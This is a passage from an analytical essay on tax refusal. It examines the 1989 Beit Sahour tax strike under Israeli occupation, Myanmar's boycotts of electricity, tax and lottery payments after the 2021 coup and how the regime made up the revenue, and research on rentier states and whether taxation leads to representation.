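Israel could cite Article 48 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which lets an occupier collect existing taxes, as far as possible under the existing rules, if it pays for the territory's administration. The army told B'Tselem that it was applying collection laws older than the occupation and that it spent all the money on the territories. It argued that refusal was part of a violent effort to destroy the administration that provided schools, hospitals and roads. An Israeli security source told The Christian Science Monitor that if people refused to pay, the state had to seize their property.

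VAT was harder to justify because it was a new tax. Article 43 requires an occupier to respect the laws in force "unless absolutely prevented". Eight Palestinians challenged the tax in 1981, and Israel's High Court of Justice ruled against them in the Abu Itta case. The court held that a long occupation may require changes to the tax system, and that Israel's own VAT made a matching tax necessary to keep the two economies in balance. Gerard von Glahn, an international lawyer who had testified as an expert in the case, disagreed. He argued that an occupier may impose a new tax only for the residents' benefit, and that the court had not seen enough proof that VAT benefited them.

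The residents went further and argued that Israel had lost the right to collect even the old taxes. Many believed that they were paying for soldiers, informers and roads to Jewish settlements, but neither side could settle the point because Israel had published no full account of what it raised and spent in the territories. The demand for representation was politically powerful but had little basis in the Hague Regulations, which allow an unelected army to collect taxes.

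The residents had a stronger legal case against the methods of collection. Article 50 forbids punishing a whole population for the acts of individuals, and the army had besieged 12,000 people over the debts of about 320 merchants. Officials also took furniture from Suhil Hanuna, a construction worker whose Israeli employer had already deducted his tax. Soldiers often kept no list of what they took. When Tawil's mother asked a soldier about this, he said a list made no difference because the family did not want to pay.

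### What the taxes were worth

The town's taxes can be estimated from its share of the West Bank's population or from what its merchants had paid before. Direct taxes and VAT, the main taxes that merchants could withhold, raised about NIS 99 million in the West Bank in the year to March 1989. Beit Sahour had about 1.3% of the West Bank's roughly 900,000 people, so an average share would have been NIS 1.3 million. Merchants who told B'Tselem what they had previously paid gave figures between a few thousand shekels and about NIS 9,000 a year in one of these taxes. If all 320 merchants had owed NIS 10,000, the total would have been NIS 3.2 million.

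The budget for the West Bank and Gaza was NIS 486 million, so the town's taxes were worth between 0.3 and 0.7% of it. The lower figure is about the share that Bardoli's farmers withheld from Bombay in 1928. The sum was trivial for the Israeli state. The higher estimate comes to about $1.6 million. The Palestine Liberation Organization's representative at the UN put American economic and military aid to Israel at about $2.9 billion a year. At that rate, Israel would have received $1.6 million in about five hours.

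The occupation administration needed taxes from the territories as a whole. Israel had paid nearly all of the administration's costs just after 1967, but only 7 to 9% by the late 1980s. Lazar argues that even the wider refusal did not leave the administration short of money, because revenue exceeded official forecasts by NIS 110 million over two years. But officials had expected tax collection to fall during the uprising, so exceeding the forecasts does not prove that refusal had no effect on revenue. In Lazar's own tables, West Bank tax receipts fell by 5.7% in the year to March 1989, or about 20% after inflation. Incomes had also fallen, and the figures do not separate the effect of lower incomes from the effect of refusal.

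The siege made little financial sense as a way to collect debts. Goods worth NIS 3 million would have raised NIS 1.2 million to NIS 1.5 million at auction, before subtracting the cost of the soldiers, trucks and storage. Lazar also reports that the army did not coordinate the operation with Israel's income tax commissioner, and concludes that the operation was not meant to fill a gap in the budget.

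Fear that other towns would do the same explains the effort much better. If the whole West Bank had stopped paying the taxes that Beit Sahour refused, the administration would have lost a fifth of its budget and looked unable to govern. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the authorities had "drawn the line" because they feared disobedience could spread.

Beit Sahour's tax refusal did not spread far. Palestinians elsewhere held a five-day strike in support, and PLO employees in Tunis gave up part of their salaries to compensate the town's residents. But other towns were more divided and could not organise a similar refusal under military control. In Gaza, a months-long campaign against new identity cards for travel to Israel was gradually collapsing.

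### The patriarchs and the veto

The siege drew more attention abroad than the unpaid taxes had. On 27 October soldiers turned away the Greek Orthodox, Armenian and Roman Catholic patriarchs of Jerusalem, who had come to pray with their congregations and distribute food. The patriarchs held a news conference, and church leaders announced a mass prayer meeting and invited President George H. W. Bush to send a representative to it. Two days later the army let seven left-wing members of the Israeli parliament into the town, and two days after that it lifted the siege.

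This timing suggests that the churches hastened the end. The army said it had finished its work, since everyone who owed taxes had paid, lost property or gone to jail. Both explanations could be true, since the army could leave once it had emptied the shops, and staying had become embarrassing. It returned on 5 November, when 1,500 soldiers surrounded the town during the prayers, according to the PLO's account in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Eighty-Seventh Meeting* (1989).

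Seven members of the Security Council proposed a resolution that deplored the siege and asked the secretary-general to conduct on-site monitoring of the territories. According to the United Nations, their first draft demanded that Israel return the confiscated property, but the revised text only urged it to do so. On 7 November, 14 members voted for the resolution and the United States vetoed it. The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, called the text unbalanced because it did not mention Palestinian violence, but said that his government had raised the issue of the blockade directly with Israel. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Fiftieth Meeting* (1989) also records criticism from Israel's other Western partners. Britain objected to the seizures "whatever the rights and wrongs of the tax strike", and France wanted Israel to reverse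 them.

Israel made no concession on taxation. In December Rabin told parliament that people in Beit Sahour and the rest of the territories were paying more tax than before, and that "they have learned their lesson". His claim is hard to accept as it stands for Beit Sahour, where Lazar reported two months later that officials were auctioning the seized goods because residents were still refusing to pay, or were afraid to be seen paying. The recovered share c in the opening formula may have come close to 1 or even passed it, but Israel got the money by taking people's property without their consent.

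The residents suffered nearly all the losses. Many homes were almost empty, carpenters had no tools, and pharmacies closed because they had nothing left to sell. NIS 3 million divided among 320 merchants is about NIS 9,400 each, roughly a year's tax for a fairly large taxpayer. Merchants like Tawil lost many times that.

### Refusal without a vote

Israel treated its own taxpayers differently. In October 1989 Mordechai Baraket, a department head in Israeli customs, told the newspaper *Ha'aretz* that he would "be hanged in Zion Square", in Jerusalem, if he used even part of these measures inside Israel. When the transport ministry planned to withhold driving licences from Israelis with unpaid parking fines, a public outcry forced the minister to drop the plan. Order 1262 imposed much the same penalty on Palestinians for unpaid taxes, but they could not vote in Israeli elections, so ministers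 did not risk losing their votes by enforcing it.

The courts gave the residents little help. Residents could appeal a tax assessment only to boards appointed by the military commanders, usually made up of army or Civil Administration officers. In July 1989 the High Court accepted that officials had no right to hold people's identity cards until they paid their debts, but it rejected the petition because the army had just issued its own order against the practice. Lazar found that the confiscations continued.

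The residents also had no allies in the offices that taxed them. Defection, one of the four channels of pressure, had largely taken place before the siege began. The Palestinians who staffed the tax offices had resigned together early in the uprising, under threat according to the army, which nearly stopped collection. But the Israelis who replaced them came with a military escort and did not have to live among the people whose shops they emptied.

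## Myanmar since the 2021 coup

On 1 February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. By March hardly anyone in the two largest cities was paying the state for electricity, and many people were also refusing to pay taxes or buy state lottery tickets. They wanted the army to give up power, whereas Bardoli's farmers had wanted a lower tax assessment and Irish households had wanted a charge abolished. The refusal cost the state a far larger share of its revenue than either of those campaigns had, but the army was still in power in late 2026.

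Many of the figures come from parties to the conflict. Politicians from the ousted government and their allies formed a rival administration, the National Unity Government (NUG), in the spring of 2021. Its officials have an interest in showing that the refusal hurt the regime, and the regime's tax office has the opposite interest. World Bank analyses rely largely on budgets that the regime published, although the Bank also surveys firms.

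### The walkout and the boycotts

After the coup, civil servants walked out in the Civil Disobedience Movement, which came to include refusing to pay the state. The strike made refusal safer, because power offices without clerks send fewer bills and disconnect fewer homes. According to RFA's *Electricity Bill Boycott Denies Myanmar Military US $1 Billion in Power Revenues*, the electricity department had dismissed more than 4,000 employees by July 2021 and was short of staff.

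The lottery boycott helped pay for the strike. In August 2021 the NUG started its own lottery to support civil servants who had given up their salaries, and sold all 50,000 tickets in just over an hour. The state lottery's income fell from 160 billion kyat to 86 billion in the year to September 2021, according to regime tax office figures cited in Myanmar Now's *Tax revenue falls by more than a third under coup regime*. Because buying lottery tickets is voluntary, the boycott was lawful and not strictly tax refusal, much like the boycott of foreign cloth in British India.

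Shoppers also found a way to refuse a sales tax. Shops and hotels usually pay Myanmar's commercial tax by buying stamps from the tax office and sticking them on customers' receipts. The World Bank's *Myanmar Fiscal Monitoring* (2022) cites reports that several businesses stopped using the stamps or agreed when customers asked not to pay the tax. British shops, by contrast, had kept collecting the VAT that replaced part of the poll tax. It is easier for a small business dealing in cash to skip a sales tax than for a supermarket chain with computerised accounts.

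### Why an electricity bill worked like a tax

Households in Myanmar's cities bought their electricity from state-owned companies and could not switch to another supplier. Their payments went to a ministry that the army now controlled. One Mandalay resident told RFA that electricity income was "definitely a part of the government machinery" and that refusing it would help starve the regime. People paid for electricity after using it, so they still had the money when the bill came.

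An unpaid electricity bill can hurt a government more than an unpaid tax of the same size, because the government has already paid for the fuel and the power plants. But a power company can disconnect a household that refuses to pay, without a court order or a bailiff.

The best-known payment rates come from the Independent Economists of Myanmar, who found that only 2% of customers in Yangon and 3% in Mandalay paid in March 2021, RFA reported. In September the NUG's finance minister, Tin Tun Naing, said that 98% were refusing to pay in Yangon region, 97% in Mandalay region and about 80% elsewhere. His Yangon and Mandalay figures equal 100% minus the economists' March rates, so they may come from the same data rather than a new count.

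Tin Tun Naing also estimated that the regime had lost 2 trillion kyat, or about $1 billion, in seven months. This is probably too high. The economists put the loss at 100 billion kyat a month, or 700 billion over seven months, and calculated that the ministry's revenue had fallen by 90%. On those figures, the ministry would normally have collected about 780 billion kyat in seven months, so it could not have lost 2 trillion. The two estimates may cover different kinds of customer, since the NUG told businesses as well as households to stop paying, but that would have to explain a nearly threefold difference.

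Some people failed to pay for reasons other than protest. A leaked directive showed that Yangon customers already owed 281 billion kyat from the second half of 2020, before the coup. With so many staff on strike, others may never have received a bill. Later, people were afraid to pay. In July 2021 a bomb at a Mandalay power office killed an employee and a man waiting to pay his bill, and an armed group that bombed offices in Yangon called the explosions a warning against forcing people to pay. A 30-year-old Yangon man told RFA that he had at first withheld payment in protest, but that even people who did not oppose the army were now afraid to pay. But the bombings came months after the March figures, so they cannot explain the first collapse in payment.

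### How much of the lost tax was refusal

Tax revenue fell by 35%, from 7.3 trillion kyat in the year to September 2020 to 4.7 trillion in the year to September 2021, although the army had ruled for only eight months of the second year. Income tax revenue fell by 40%.

The economy was also shrinking, which would have reduced tax receipts even if everyone had paid. According to World Bank figures, taxes fell from 6.5% of GDP to 4.9%. If the state had still collected 6.5% of the smaller economy, it would have received about 6.3 trillion kyat. By this rough estimate, the smaller economy accounts for about 1 trillion kyat of the loss, and the lower rate of collection for about 1.6 trillion.

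Even the 1.6 trillion is an upper limit on what people refused to pay, because revenue also falls when firms make no profit or tax offices are on strike. In a World Bank survey of 473 firms in April 2022, 69% had paid no tax in the previous three months, but 53% had given the same answer in the months before the coup. The rise of 16 percentage points is a better sign of the coup's effect than the 69%, though it also includes firms that could not pay.

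### Gas, state enterprises and bank loans

Taxes had never supplied most of the state's income. They made up about 27% of revenue in the year before the coup, so the government would have kept nearly three-quarters of its income even if every taxpayer had refused to pay. Another 64% came from non-tax sources, mostly state enterprises in the energy sector.

Myanmar Now gives a different breakdown, based on the 2019–20 budget, in which the central bank and other state banks covered 50% of government spending and taxes covered 32%. The banks' share is hard to reconcile with World Bank figures, which show the central bank meeting only 17% of the government's borrowing needs in the 2020 and 2021 budgets. In both breakdowns, though, taxes supplied less than a third.

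Much of the foreign currency came from natural gas, which the state-owned Myanma Oil and Gas Enterprise sells mainly to Thailand and China. NUG officials' estimates of the company's income in the year to March 2023 range from $860 million to $1.5 billion. The buyers are foreign companies and governments, so Myanmar's citizens had no gas payments to withhold.

The state's heavy spending on electricity offset its income from gas sales. The World Bank's *Myanmar Fiscal Monitoring* (2023) estimates that energy revenue rose to 8.2% of GDP that year, while energy spending rose to 9.6%. The electricity boycott may have contributed to this deficit, because the state still had to pay for the power that boycotters used.

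### Disconnections, new taxes and forced exchange

In May 2021, Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the coup, asked people to pay their electricity bills. In July the electricity ministry warned that it could supply power only if it earned enough from sales. It then told local offices to cut off customers with bills outstanding since March. In November it threatened force, which may have worked, according to Myanmar Now. Years later, after the army had retaken the town of Kalay, electricity staff demanded two years of arrears and threatened to remove meters. According to Burma News International's *Myanmar junta demands two years of back-payment for electricity in powerless Kalay*, the town had no electricity during those two years.

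At the start of 2022 the regime put a 20,000-kyat tax on SIM cards, which had cost 1,000 kyat, and a 15% tax on internet services. Sellers and phone companies handed over these taxes, so customers could avoid them only by giving up the service. The Irrawaddy's *Myanmar's Cash-Strapped Junta Hikes Taxes, Utilities Despite Surging Inflation* (2023) lists later increases, including vehicle registration fees that were triple their pre-coup level. The regime also taxed migrant workers' foreign earnings at 10% or more. It ordered them to send at least a quarter of those earnings home through the country's banks, and anyone who disobeyed faced a three-year ban on working abroad.

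Forced currency exchange worked as another hidden tax. Abuza (2023) reports in *The National Unity Government's Revenue Denial Strategy* that the regime made people and firms sell unauthorised foreign currency holdings above $10,000 at the official rate of 2,100 kyat to the dollar, when the market rate was about 3,900. For every $100 they sold, they received 210,000 kyat instead of about 390,000, a loss of about 46%. Banks could exchange money already in accounts without the owner's help, much as employers withhold income tax.

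These measures seem to have reduced refusal, although the economy was also recovering from its worst year. The World Bank's two reports show tax collection rising again while the government planned to rely more and more on its central bank.

| Period | Tax as a share of GDP | Firms that had paid no tax in the past three months | Central bank's planned share of government financing |
|---|---|---|---|
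| Year to September 2020 | 6.5% | 53% (August 2020 to January 2021) | 17% |
| Year to September 2021 | 4.9% | No figure | 17% |
| Six months to March 2022 | 5.3% | 69% (April 2022) | 55% |
| Year to March 2023 (estimate) | 5.8% | 57% (April 2023) | 65% |

The regime published the financing plans, but the central bank's actual lending may have differed. The 17% is an average for the two budgets before the coup.

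### How printing money passed on the cost

The government pays soldiers and suppliers with money its central bank creates, and they then spend it. If the economy produces no more goods than before, the extra money pushes up prices, so each kyat people already hold buys less. The government gains because it spends the new money before prices have fully risen.

The loss to someone who holds cash for a year is:

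loss of buying power = savings × i ÷ (1 + i)

Suppose a family refuses to pay electricity bills of 5,000 kyat a month, withholding 60,000 kyat over a year. If it keeps 600,000 kyat at home and inflation is 20%, those savings lose 100,000 kyat of buying power in the same year. A neighbour who paid every bill loses just as much on the same savings. People who own gold, dollars or land can escape much of the loss, but workers whose wages rise more slowly than prices cannot.

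Central bank lending to the government rose from 2.9 trillion kyat in 2020 to 11.7 trillion in 2021 before falling to 7.9 trillion in 2022, according to figures that an NUG official gave Abuza. In *The Military, Money, and Myanmar*, Turnell (2025) estimates that the regime has printed up to 30 trillion kyat in banknotes since the coup, compared with just over 3 trillion in the civilian government's last year. Turnell advised Aung San Suu Kyi, spent 650 days in the regime's prisons and now advises the NUG's interim central bank. Some new notes only replace worn ones, so the lending figures are a better guide to how much money the regime created.

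Inflation rose from 7.5% in September 2021 to 32% a year later. Printing money, wartime disruption of trade and the regime's import restrictions all contributed. In 2026 fuel prices jumped after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and The Star's *Myanmar inflation hits 25% on US-Iran fuel shock* (2026) links that year's inflation peak to the conflict. At 20% annual inflation, prices double in about four years.

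People try to avoid this loss by exchanging their kyat for something that keeps its value. The regime responded by arresting currency and gold dealers and restricting bank withdrawals. Turnell argues that such coercion destroys trust in the kyat, so the regime needs still more coercion. The regime can therefore make up for refused taxes by creating money only up to a limit, which it had not reached after more than five years.

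### Sanctions and rival tax collectors

The regime could print kyat to pay its soldiers, but it needed foreign currency for imported weapons and fuel. The NUG therefore tried to cut off money that citizens could not withhold, by asking foreign companies to pay their taxes into escrow accounts, to be held until a civilian government returned. The brewers Heineken and Carlsberg, which had businesses in Myanmar to lose, publicly refused.

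The NUG made a similar demand of PTTEP, a Thai state-owned energy company that invests in Myanmar's gas fields and pays Myanmar's state gas company. PTTEP ignored the NUG's first letter in 2021. After a second letter in 2023 and a threat of international arbitration, the company invited NUG representatives to talks, according to an NUG official.

Foreign governments were more successful at blocking money. Nine days after the coup, the United States froze about $1 billion that Myanmar's central bank held in New York. An NUG official told Abuza that European and British sanctions on the state gas company had put another $504 million into escrow. But the American sanctions on the company only bar American financial institutions from serving it, so a Thai buyer can still pay in baht. Turnell thinks the United States left this gap as a concession to Thailand.

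The regime also moved its business to banks that were not under sanctions. In June 2023 the United States sanctioned two state banks that handled most of the regime's foreign payments. Turnell cites United Nations figures showing that the two banks' international transactions fell from over $500 million in the first quarter of that year to just over $80 million in the second. Those of a third state bank rose from under $80 million to $495 million.

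The opposition NUG also collected taxes, and by July 2023 it claimed to be doing so in 38 of the country's 330 townships. Money that the regime loses this way funds its enemies, which ordinary tax refusal does not do. But people in a war may also face several tax collectors at once, and households cannot safely refuse the armed ones. Burma News International's *Kokang Army to Impose Annual Tax on Solar Power Users* reports that an ethnic armed group in Shan State announced a yearly charge of about $100 per kilowatt of solar panels. Its *Junta-Backed Militia Extorts Civilians Through Sentry Fees and Conscription Taxes* cites opposition and civil society sources who say that a militia on the regime's side forces residents of central Myanmar to pay for sentries and conscription.

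### The regime's finances in 2026

Min Aung Hlaing remained in charge after the regime's elections in 2025 and 2026. In August 2026 he blamed sanctions for the weak economy, according to DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing blames western sanctions for stagnant economy* (2026). The dollar then cost about 4,400 kyat, up from 1,300 before the coup.

Tax collection was still weak in the year to March 2026, but *Shock Amid Fragility* (2026), a World Bank economic monitor, attributes this to struggling businesses and does not mention tax refusal. State enterprises supported revenue, and the deficit was about 5.5% of GDP. Direct borrowing from the central bank fell somewhat, and the government borrowed more from commercial banks, which buy its debt with depositors' money.

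In December the World Bank cut its growth forecast for the 2026-27 fiscal year to 1%. Inflation averaged 21.6% over the first seven months of that year, according to Xinhua's *World Bank cuts Myanmar's GDP growth forecast to 1 pct for FY2026-27* (2026). ABC News' *World Bank downgrades forecast as war and inflation drag* (2026) reports that exports of precious stones, an important source of the regime's income, nevertheless rose by 35%. Activists quoted in DVB's *Activists warn offshore gas projects and Russian deals to fuel Myanmar regime* (2026) say a new offshore gas field may begin to provide money in 2028.

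### What the refusal achieved

In its first eight months, the refusal cost the regime at most about 2.4 trillion kyat, including 1.6 trillion in taxes and, at the economists' monthly rate, 0.8 trillion in electricity bills. That was 9% of the previous year's revenue, about thirty times the share that Bardoli's farmers or Irish households withheld. But central bank lending rose by 8.8 trillion kyat in 2021, more than three times the loss. Even with the NUG's higher estimate for electricity, the increase in lending was more than twice the loss.

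The regime also put military spending ahead of public services. Combined spending on health and education fell from 3.6% of GDP in 2020 to 1.8% in the year to March 2023, and the next budget raised military spending by half. Unpaid electricity bills left less money for power producers, which contributed to the blackouts of 2022. People who refused to pay therefore suffered some of the harm themselves, as patients, parents and electricity users. Much of that harm might have happened anyway, since a government fighting a growing war would probably have cut services and printed money even with full tax receipts.

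The refusal showed how few people accepted the coup, and it probably pushed the regime to print money sooner than it wanted to. In 2023, Abuza hoped that cutting off revenue might eventually persuade officers that they could not win the war. As evidence of strain, he noted that an army-owned conglomerate had paid soldiers no dividends since the coup, although they had to buy its shares out of their pay. Boycotts may have contributed, but so may sanctions and the collapse of the economy.

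The army had little reason to compromise with the refusers. The Bombay government could grant an inquiry and the Irish government could drop a charge without changing who governed, but to satisfy the refusers the generals would have had to give up power. They also did not have to win a free election, as Conservative MPs did after the poll tax. Thousands of officials defected, and the regime put military officers into the central bank and the largest state bank. Defections had helped the refusers at Bardoli, but Myanmar's regime could do without many of its clerks as long as enough soldiers stayed, and it could pay those soldiers with newly created money.

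## Oil states and the link between taxation and representation

Myanmar's generals could draw on gas revenue that didn't come from citizens. In parts of the Gulf, most government revenue has come from oil and gas. Citizens there pay no income tax on their wages, so they have almost no tax to refuse. Whether this has reduced their political power depends on how far rulers grant representation in exchange for taxes, as the theory of the fiscal bargain claims.

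### The fiscal bargain in steps

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A ruler needs money, usually for a war, and does not own enough.
2. Subjects own the wealth and can hide it, move it or stop producing it, so taking it by force costs a lot and brings in little.
3. Subjects who have agreed to a tax hand over more of it, with less trouble.
4. To get their agreement, the ruler gives them some say over policy.
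5. Wars keep coming, so the ruler has to keep asking, and occasional meetings with taxpayers turn into a parliament.

Scholars have explained different parts of the link between taxation and representation. Charles Tilly, who edited *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975), stressed the cost of war. Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that English kings conceded more than French kings because they were in a weaker position against their subjects.

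Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that rulers concede more to citizens whose assets are easier to move. In an invented example, a ruler takes half of any income within reach. A landowner earns 100 and cannot move the land, so the ruler gets 50 without offering anything in return. A merchant also earns 100 but can send 80 of it abroad, which leaves the ruler half of 20, or 10. The ruler could offer to end a war that is hurting trade if the merchant keeps the 80 in the country and pays 25 in total. The ruler would collect 15 more this way, and the merchant would accept if peace and the saved cost of moving the money were worth more than the extra 15 in tax.

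Merchants of this kind can leave, or credibly threaten to, without breaking the law. People who cannot leave, such as Bardoli's farmers, can refuse to pay taxes instead, but this is riskier because the government can still seize their land and cattle.

The model also explains why the bargain can leave most people out. Bates and Lien write that "specific fractions of the private sector" gain control over policy in the model. A parliament of wool merchants, for example, may do little for shepherds. Bates and Lien treat this selective control as a clue to the limits of democracy as well as its origins.

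Some historians of England think the argument has the ruler's position backwards. Boucoyannis (2014), in *Taxation of the Rich and the Origins of Constitutionalism*, argues that representative institutions took hold only where rulers could compel the most powerful people to contribute, which gave those people a reason to make negotiations with the ruler regular. A research summary published by the Scholars Strategy Network makes the same case about England, where the government forced the richest people to lend it huge sums and often did not repay them in full.

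The two accounts disagree about whether parliaments came from weak rulers or strong ones. They can be partly reconciled, because a king might be strong enough to make barons pay something but too weak to collect it every year without their help. What matters most for oil states is that in both accounts the ruler needs money from people at home. A ruler with oil has less reason to bargain with the rich or to compel them.

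### What makes a state a rentier state

Early in the twentieth century, economists used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money abroad. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, which defined it as a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Rent here means income well above the cost of producing something. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the definition. The rent must come from foreigners and go directly to the state, and only a few people may be involved in earning it, while the rest of the population distributes or lives on it.

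Ross (2001) points out in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* that this definition is not limited to oil. Copper or diamonds could qualify. Farm exports mostly do not, because they earn little rent, the money goes to private sellers, and farming employs many people.

Giacomo Luciani, who edited *The Rentier State* (1987) with Beblawi, argued that the fiscal bargain works in reverse in oil states. A government with enough oil money taxes its people lightly or not at all, and they demand less representation in return. Ross calls this the taxation effect and distinguishes it from other ways oil could keep a ruler in power. The government can buy support with jobs and subsidies, stop independent groups from forming, or pay for a larger army and police. Growth based on oil may also fail to produce the educated, specialised workforce that often presses for democracy.

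Only the taxation effect involves citizens losing the power to refuse taxes. The other effects would weaken citizens even if they still paid. For instance, the government could have prevented the Bardoli campaign by breaking up Patel's network there, without giving up any land revenue.

The taxation effect has some historical support in the Middle East. Laurie Brand found that when aid and workers' remittances to Jordan fell in the 1980s, pressure for political representation grew. John Waterbury was not convinced that this was a general pattern, writing that heavy taxes in the Middle East had produced revolts but "no translation of tax burden into pressures for democratization". Saudi Arabia has since provided another example that supports Waterbury's view. It introduced a 5% value-added tax in 2018 and tripled the rate in 2020, but still has no elected national parliament. However, shops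 collect that tax, so Saudis did not receive a tax bill that they could refuse to pay.

### Comparing countries

Ross made the first careful statistical test, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its oil exports five years earlier as a share of GDP. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the country's earlier democracy score and the year.

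Greater dependence on oil was associated with less democracy. Dependence at the 1995 level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lower a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points, and equal dependence on other minerals would lower it by 2.1 points. Consistent with the theory of the rentier state, exports of food and other farm products did not have this effect. The oil result also held outside the Middle East.

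Ross then tested the taxation effect in the 104 countries with suitable figures. Where the share of revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits was 10 percentage points higher, the democracy score a year later was about 0.2 points higher. Adding taxes to the calculation made the apparent harm oil does to democracy 17% smaller, so taxation could explain only a small part of it. The tax effect disappeared when Ross measured democracy two or three years later instead of one, which suggests that people react to a tax rise quickly or not at all.

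Ross reports a more serious difficulty in a footnote to the same article. When he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. This comparison removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its colonial history, that might make it both rich in oil and undemocratic. The Gulf states might have been monarchies even without oil.

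In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used figures going back to 1800 to examine the theory that countries become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals rises. Of 53 resource-reliant countries, they judged that 8 fitted the theory, 19 had become more democratic as resource income grew, and 26 showed no clear pattern. In a statistical test of 163 countries, more oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no "resource curse".

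Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and objected to the comparison. Many countries became more democratic in the late twentieth century, so a small rise in an oil state's score does not show that oil did no harm. Countries without oil are the best available guide to how much the score would have risen otherwise, and their scores rose much further.

They also objected to the long time span. No country produced $100 of oil per person a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the nationalisations of the 1970s. Andersen and Ross cite one estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

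The effect of oil appears only after that change, as it should if a ruler's own revenue is what matters. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers. When the threshold for counting as an oil producer is raised from $100 to $500 per person, they did so five times as often.

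The size of the effect depends heavily on the year chosen for the break. A rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's democracy score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 1 point over five years if the break comes in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains about 3% of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984, or 4.5% if it affects only the authoritarian ones.

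*The big oil change* acknowledges that it cannot prove nationalisation was the cause, because good data on it were lacking. Its published abstract is slightly more cautious than the manuscript, saying only that Haber and Menaldo "might be correct" about the years before the 1970s. Still, the explanation fits the timing, and it is hard to think of another reason why oil and non-oil states diverged then.

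### Better figures on government revenue

Most of these studies measured how much oil a country produced or exported, but the theory is about how much money the government gets from it. That revenue was hard to study because international statistics often grouped an oil company's corporate tax with a shopkeeper's income tax and recorded oil royalties separately.

*Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) used a new dataset for 1990 to 2010 that counted all revenue from natural resources as non-tax revenue. In 29 countries, ordinary taxes supplied less than 60% of government revenue. Of these, only Botswana, Timor-Leste and Venezuela counted as democracies on average over the period, even by a generous definition.

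The paper then estimates the chance that an autocracy would become a democracy in a given year, with income, growth and tax levels set at the average for developing countries. The right-hand column extends the paper's figures to twenty years by assuming the same chance each year.

| Non-tax revenue as a share of GDP | Chance of becoming a democracy in one year | Chance within twenty years |
|---|---|---|
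| 2% | 4.2% | 58% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 45% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 27% |
| 20% | 0.44% | 8% |

The estimate in the last row is the least certain because few countries have that much non-tax revenue. At that level, the data are compatible with a yearly chance anywhere between zero and 1.3%.

The size of the estimated effect varied with the statistical method, and a few methods showed no statistically significant effect. One of those few compared each country only with itself, which limited it to the 29 countries that had changed regime. Under two of the authors' preferred methods, a country with Nigeria's level of non-tax revenue (22% of GDP) would score 31 to 43 points lower in the long run, on a scale of 0 to 100, than one with Senegal's level (1.5%).

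The results for tax itself were much weaker. Higher taxes sometimes went with more democracy, sometimes with less, and usually with neither. This fits poorly with the idea of a fiscal bargain, in which paying tax gives people their claim to representation. It suggests that oil money protects rulers mainly by letting them hire supporters and soldiers, for example, and less by sparing citizens from tax.

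But Prichard and colleagues also offer a reason why a real link might not show up. The tests check whether a rise in tax is followed by a rise in democracy. A government may instead extend democracy first, hoping that people will then pay more. Or taxpayers may resist successfully, so revenue falls before the government gives way. A tax refusal campaign that won people the right to vote would then appear in the data as a fall in tax followed by more democracy, and would count as evidence against the theory.

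*Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), the journal version of the same paper, concludes that resource wealth works against democracy rather than merely stabilising whatever government is in place. It also finds that the effect comes mainly from oil, whereas Ross had found in 2001 that other minerals were at least as harmful. The article's explanation is that governments are better at raising revenue from oil than from other minerals, which again makes government revenue the important factor.

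### Experiments on being taxed

National statistics cannot show how people think when they receive a tax bill, so a few researchers have run experiments. They tax some people, or remind them of their taxes, and compare them with others chosen at random.

The most realistic experiment took place in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Jonathan Weigel describes it in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020). Researchers randomly picked some of the city's 356 neighbourhoods, and the provincial government sent collectors door to door there to register properties and ask for a property tax. Most residents had never been asked to pay a formal tax before. Only 0.1% of owners paid in the neighbourhoods without collectors, compared with 11.6% in those with them.

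Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to attend a town hall meeting or hand in an evaluation of the government, even though taking part cost the average person about a day's household income. They came to believe that the government had more money and owed them more in return.

This is good evidence for a link between taxation and participation, though not quite the one in the theory. Nearly nine in ten owners in the taxed areas did not pay, so the extra participation cannot have come from payment alone. Being asked to pay may have been enough. A collector's visit might also encourage people to attend a meeting, whether or not money comes up, because it shows them that the provincial government exists and knows where they live. The residents were also attending meetings that the government had arranged, and nobody made payment conditional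 on getting something back.

For *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler ran a public awareness campaign with 1,863 people in a district of Java, Indonesia. The campaign led some participants to think of the district's budget as money from their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall from outside. Those led to think of taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the incumbent. The campaign only gave people information and did not change anyone's taxes.

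In six experiments in Ghana and Uganda, however, Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues found little sign that people care less about the misuse of oil money or foreign aid than about the misuse of taxes (*Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability*, 2021).

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments made different comparisons. The one in Congo compared a visit from a tax collector with no visit, while those in Ghana and Uganda compared different sources of public money. Many people seem to regard their country's oil as theirs already. If so, taxation can prompt people to make demands, but they can make the same demands without being taxed. None of the experiments could test whether a government that needs the money gives in to these demands, which is the harder part of the bargain.

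### Kuwait

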